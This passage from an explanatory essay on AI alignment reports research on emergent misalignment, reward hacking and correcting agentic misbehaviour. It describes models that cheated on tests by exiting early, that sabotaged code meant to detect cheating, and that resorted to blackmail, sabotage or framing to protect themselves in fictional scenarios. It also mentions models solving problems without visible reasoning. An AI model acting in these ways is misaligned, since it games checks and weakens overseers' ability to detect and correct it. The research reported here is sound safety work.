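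The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing reward. Both experiments show that skill can carry over to a new situation while the intended goal does not, as Hubinger and colleagues' maze was meant to illustrate. But these agents were small and had no representation of what their developers wanted.

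Language models have such ideas, and this changes how they generalize. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The trained model gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the code stayed the same but the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

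Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the network learned what sort of character would write such code, and a malicious assistant is a different character from a helpful teacher. Human evolution has no parallel to this, because natural selection worked without any existing concept of the kind of creature it favoured.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same effect in more realistic training. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed these tricks. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating,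 it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. After ordinary safety training in chat, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

They largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So two models could earn rewards by the same tricks and turn out very differently. This supports Turner's view that reward does not determine a system's goals. It also complicates the claim that you get what you train for, because the outcome depended on how the training presented the behaviour as well as on which behaviour it rewarded.

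### How far alignment training reaches

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well developers can correct a model. In its tests, the model acted as an agent in a fictional organization, where it could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an assistant did the right thing, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Using the model that scored answers in Anthropic's usual training to choose the examples worked even less well, and they suspect that this scoring model judged such situations poorly. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens (words or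 parts of words) of this material.

Training on just 3 million tokens of quite different data worked equally well. The data consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test had raised the test score without improving behaviour as much elsewhere, so a developer who looked only at that score would have been too confident.

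Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that rewards for bad behaviour probably did not cause the original misbehaviour. Nearly all of the earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and when the model had to act as an agent it fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

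On this explanation, the model reverted to older habits because its safety training had not covered this kind of situation. In the evolution argument, by contrast, a model misbehaves because it learned a proxy that once earned rewards and later failed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour such as blackmail and antisemitism as evidence of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues argue that it is distinctly human. The finding partly supports Barnett and colleagues, though a system that has learned blackmail from human stories can still do harm with it.

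More recent work gives mixed evidence on how far such corrections reach. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed fixes and trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved the target test scores for all ten without making the models less capable, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The improvements in *Teaching Claude Why* did persist through later reinforcement learning, but that later training also targeted harmlessness.

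Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He thinks alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice data's success, which was on particular tests and one audit. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes the MIRI employee's worry about unnoticed traits more pressing, because developers can correct only what they detect. Anthropic's team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

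### Training language models by mutation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, train language models by a method that borrows from evolution. They make 30 copies of a model, add small random changes to all the weights of each, and score the copies on a task. They then move the original model's weights by a weighted average of the 30 changes, counting changes that scored above average positively and those that scored below average negatively. They repeat this from the new weights.

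Qiu and colleagues compared the evolutionary method with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, on a puzzle in which the model must make a target number from a few given ones. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. With the same number of scored attempts, the evolutionary method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. This is surprising because the models have up to eight billion weights, and almost any random change to that many weights points in a useless direction. They suggest that large models may have far fewer directions that matter than they have weights.

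A second experiment bears more directly on goals. It rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, whether or not they were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolutionary method never did this in these runs, even without a penalty, and earned similar rewards.

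Qiu and colleagues think this is because their method rewards a whole neighbourhood of weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting scores badly once random changes disturb the weights. They have not tested this explanation directly, and the comparison covers a single model and a single task. Their method also differs from natural selection in most of the ways that matter to the evolution argument, since the researchers wrote the reward, chose the task and changed the network's own weights.

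Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who expects trouble from AI *because* its training resembles evolution, since the method more like evolution exploited the faulty reward less. Whitelam and colleagues' proof did not predict this difference, because it concerns mutations too small to smooth out a jagged reward. Methods that follow the same slope on average can still differ in whether they find a loophole.
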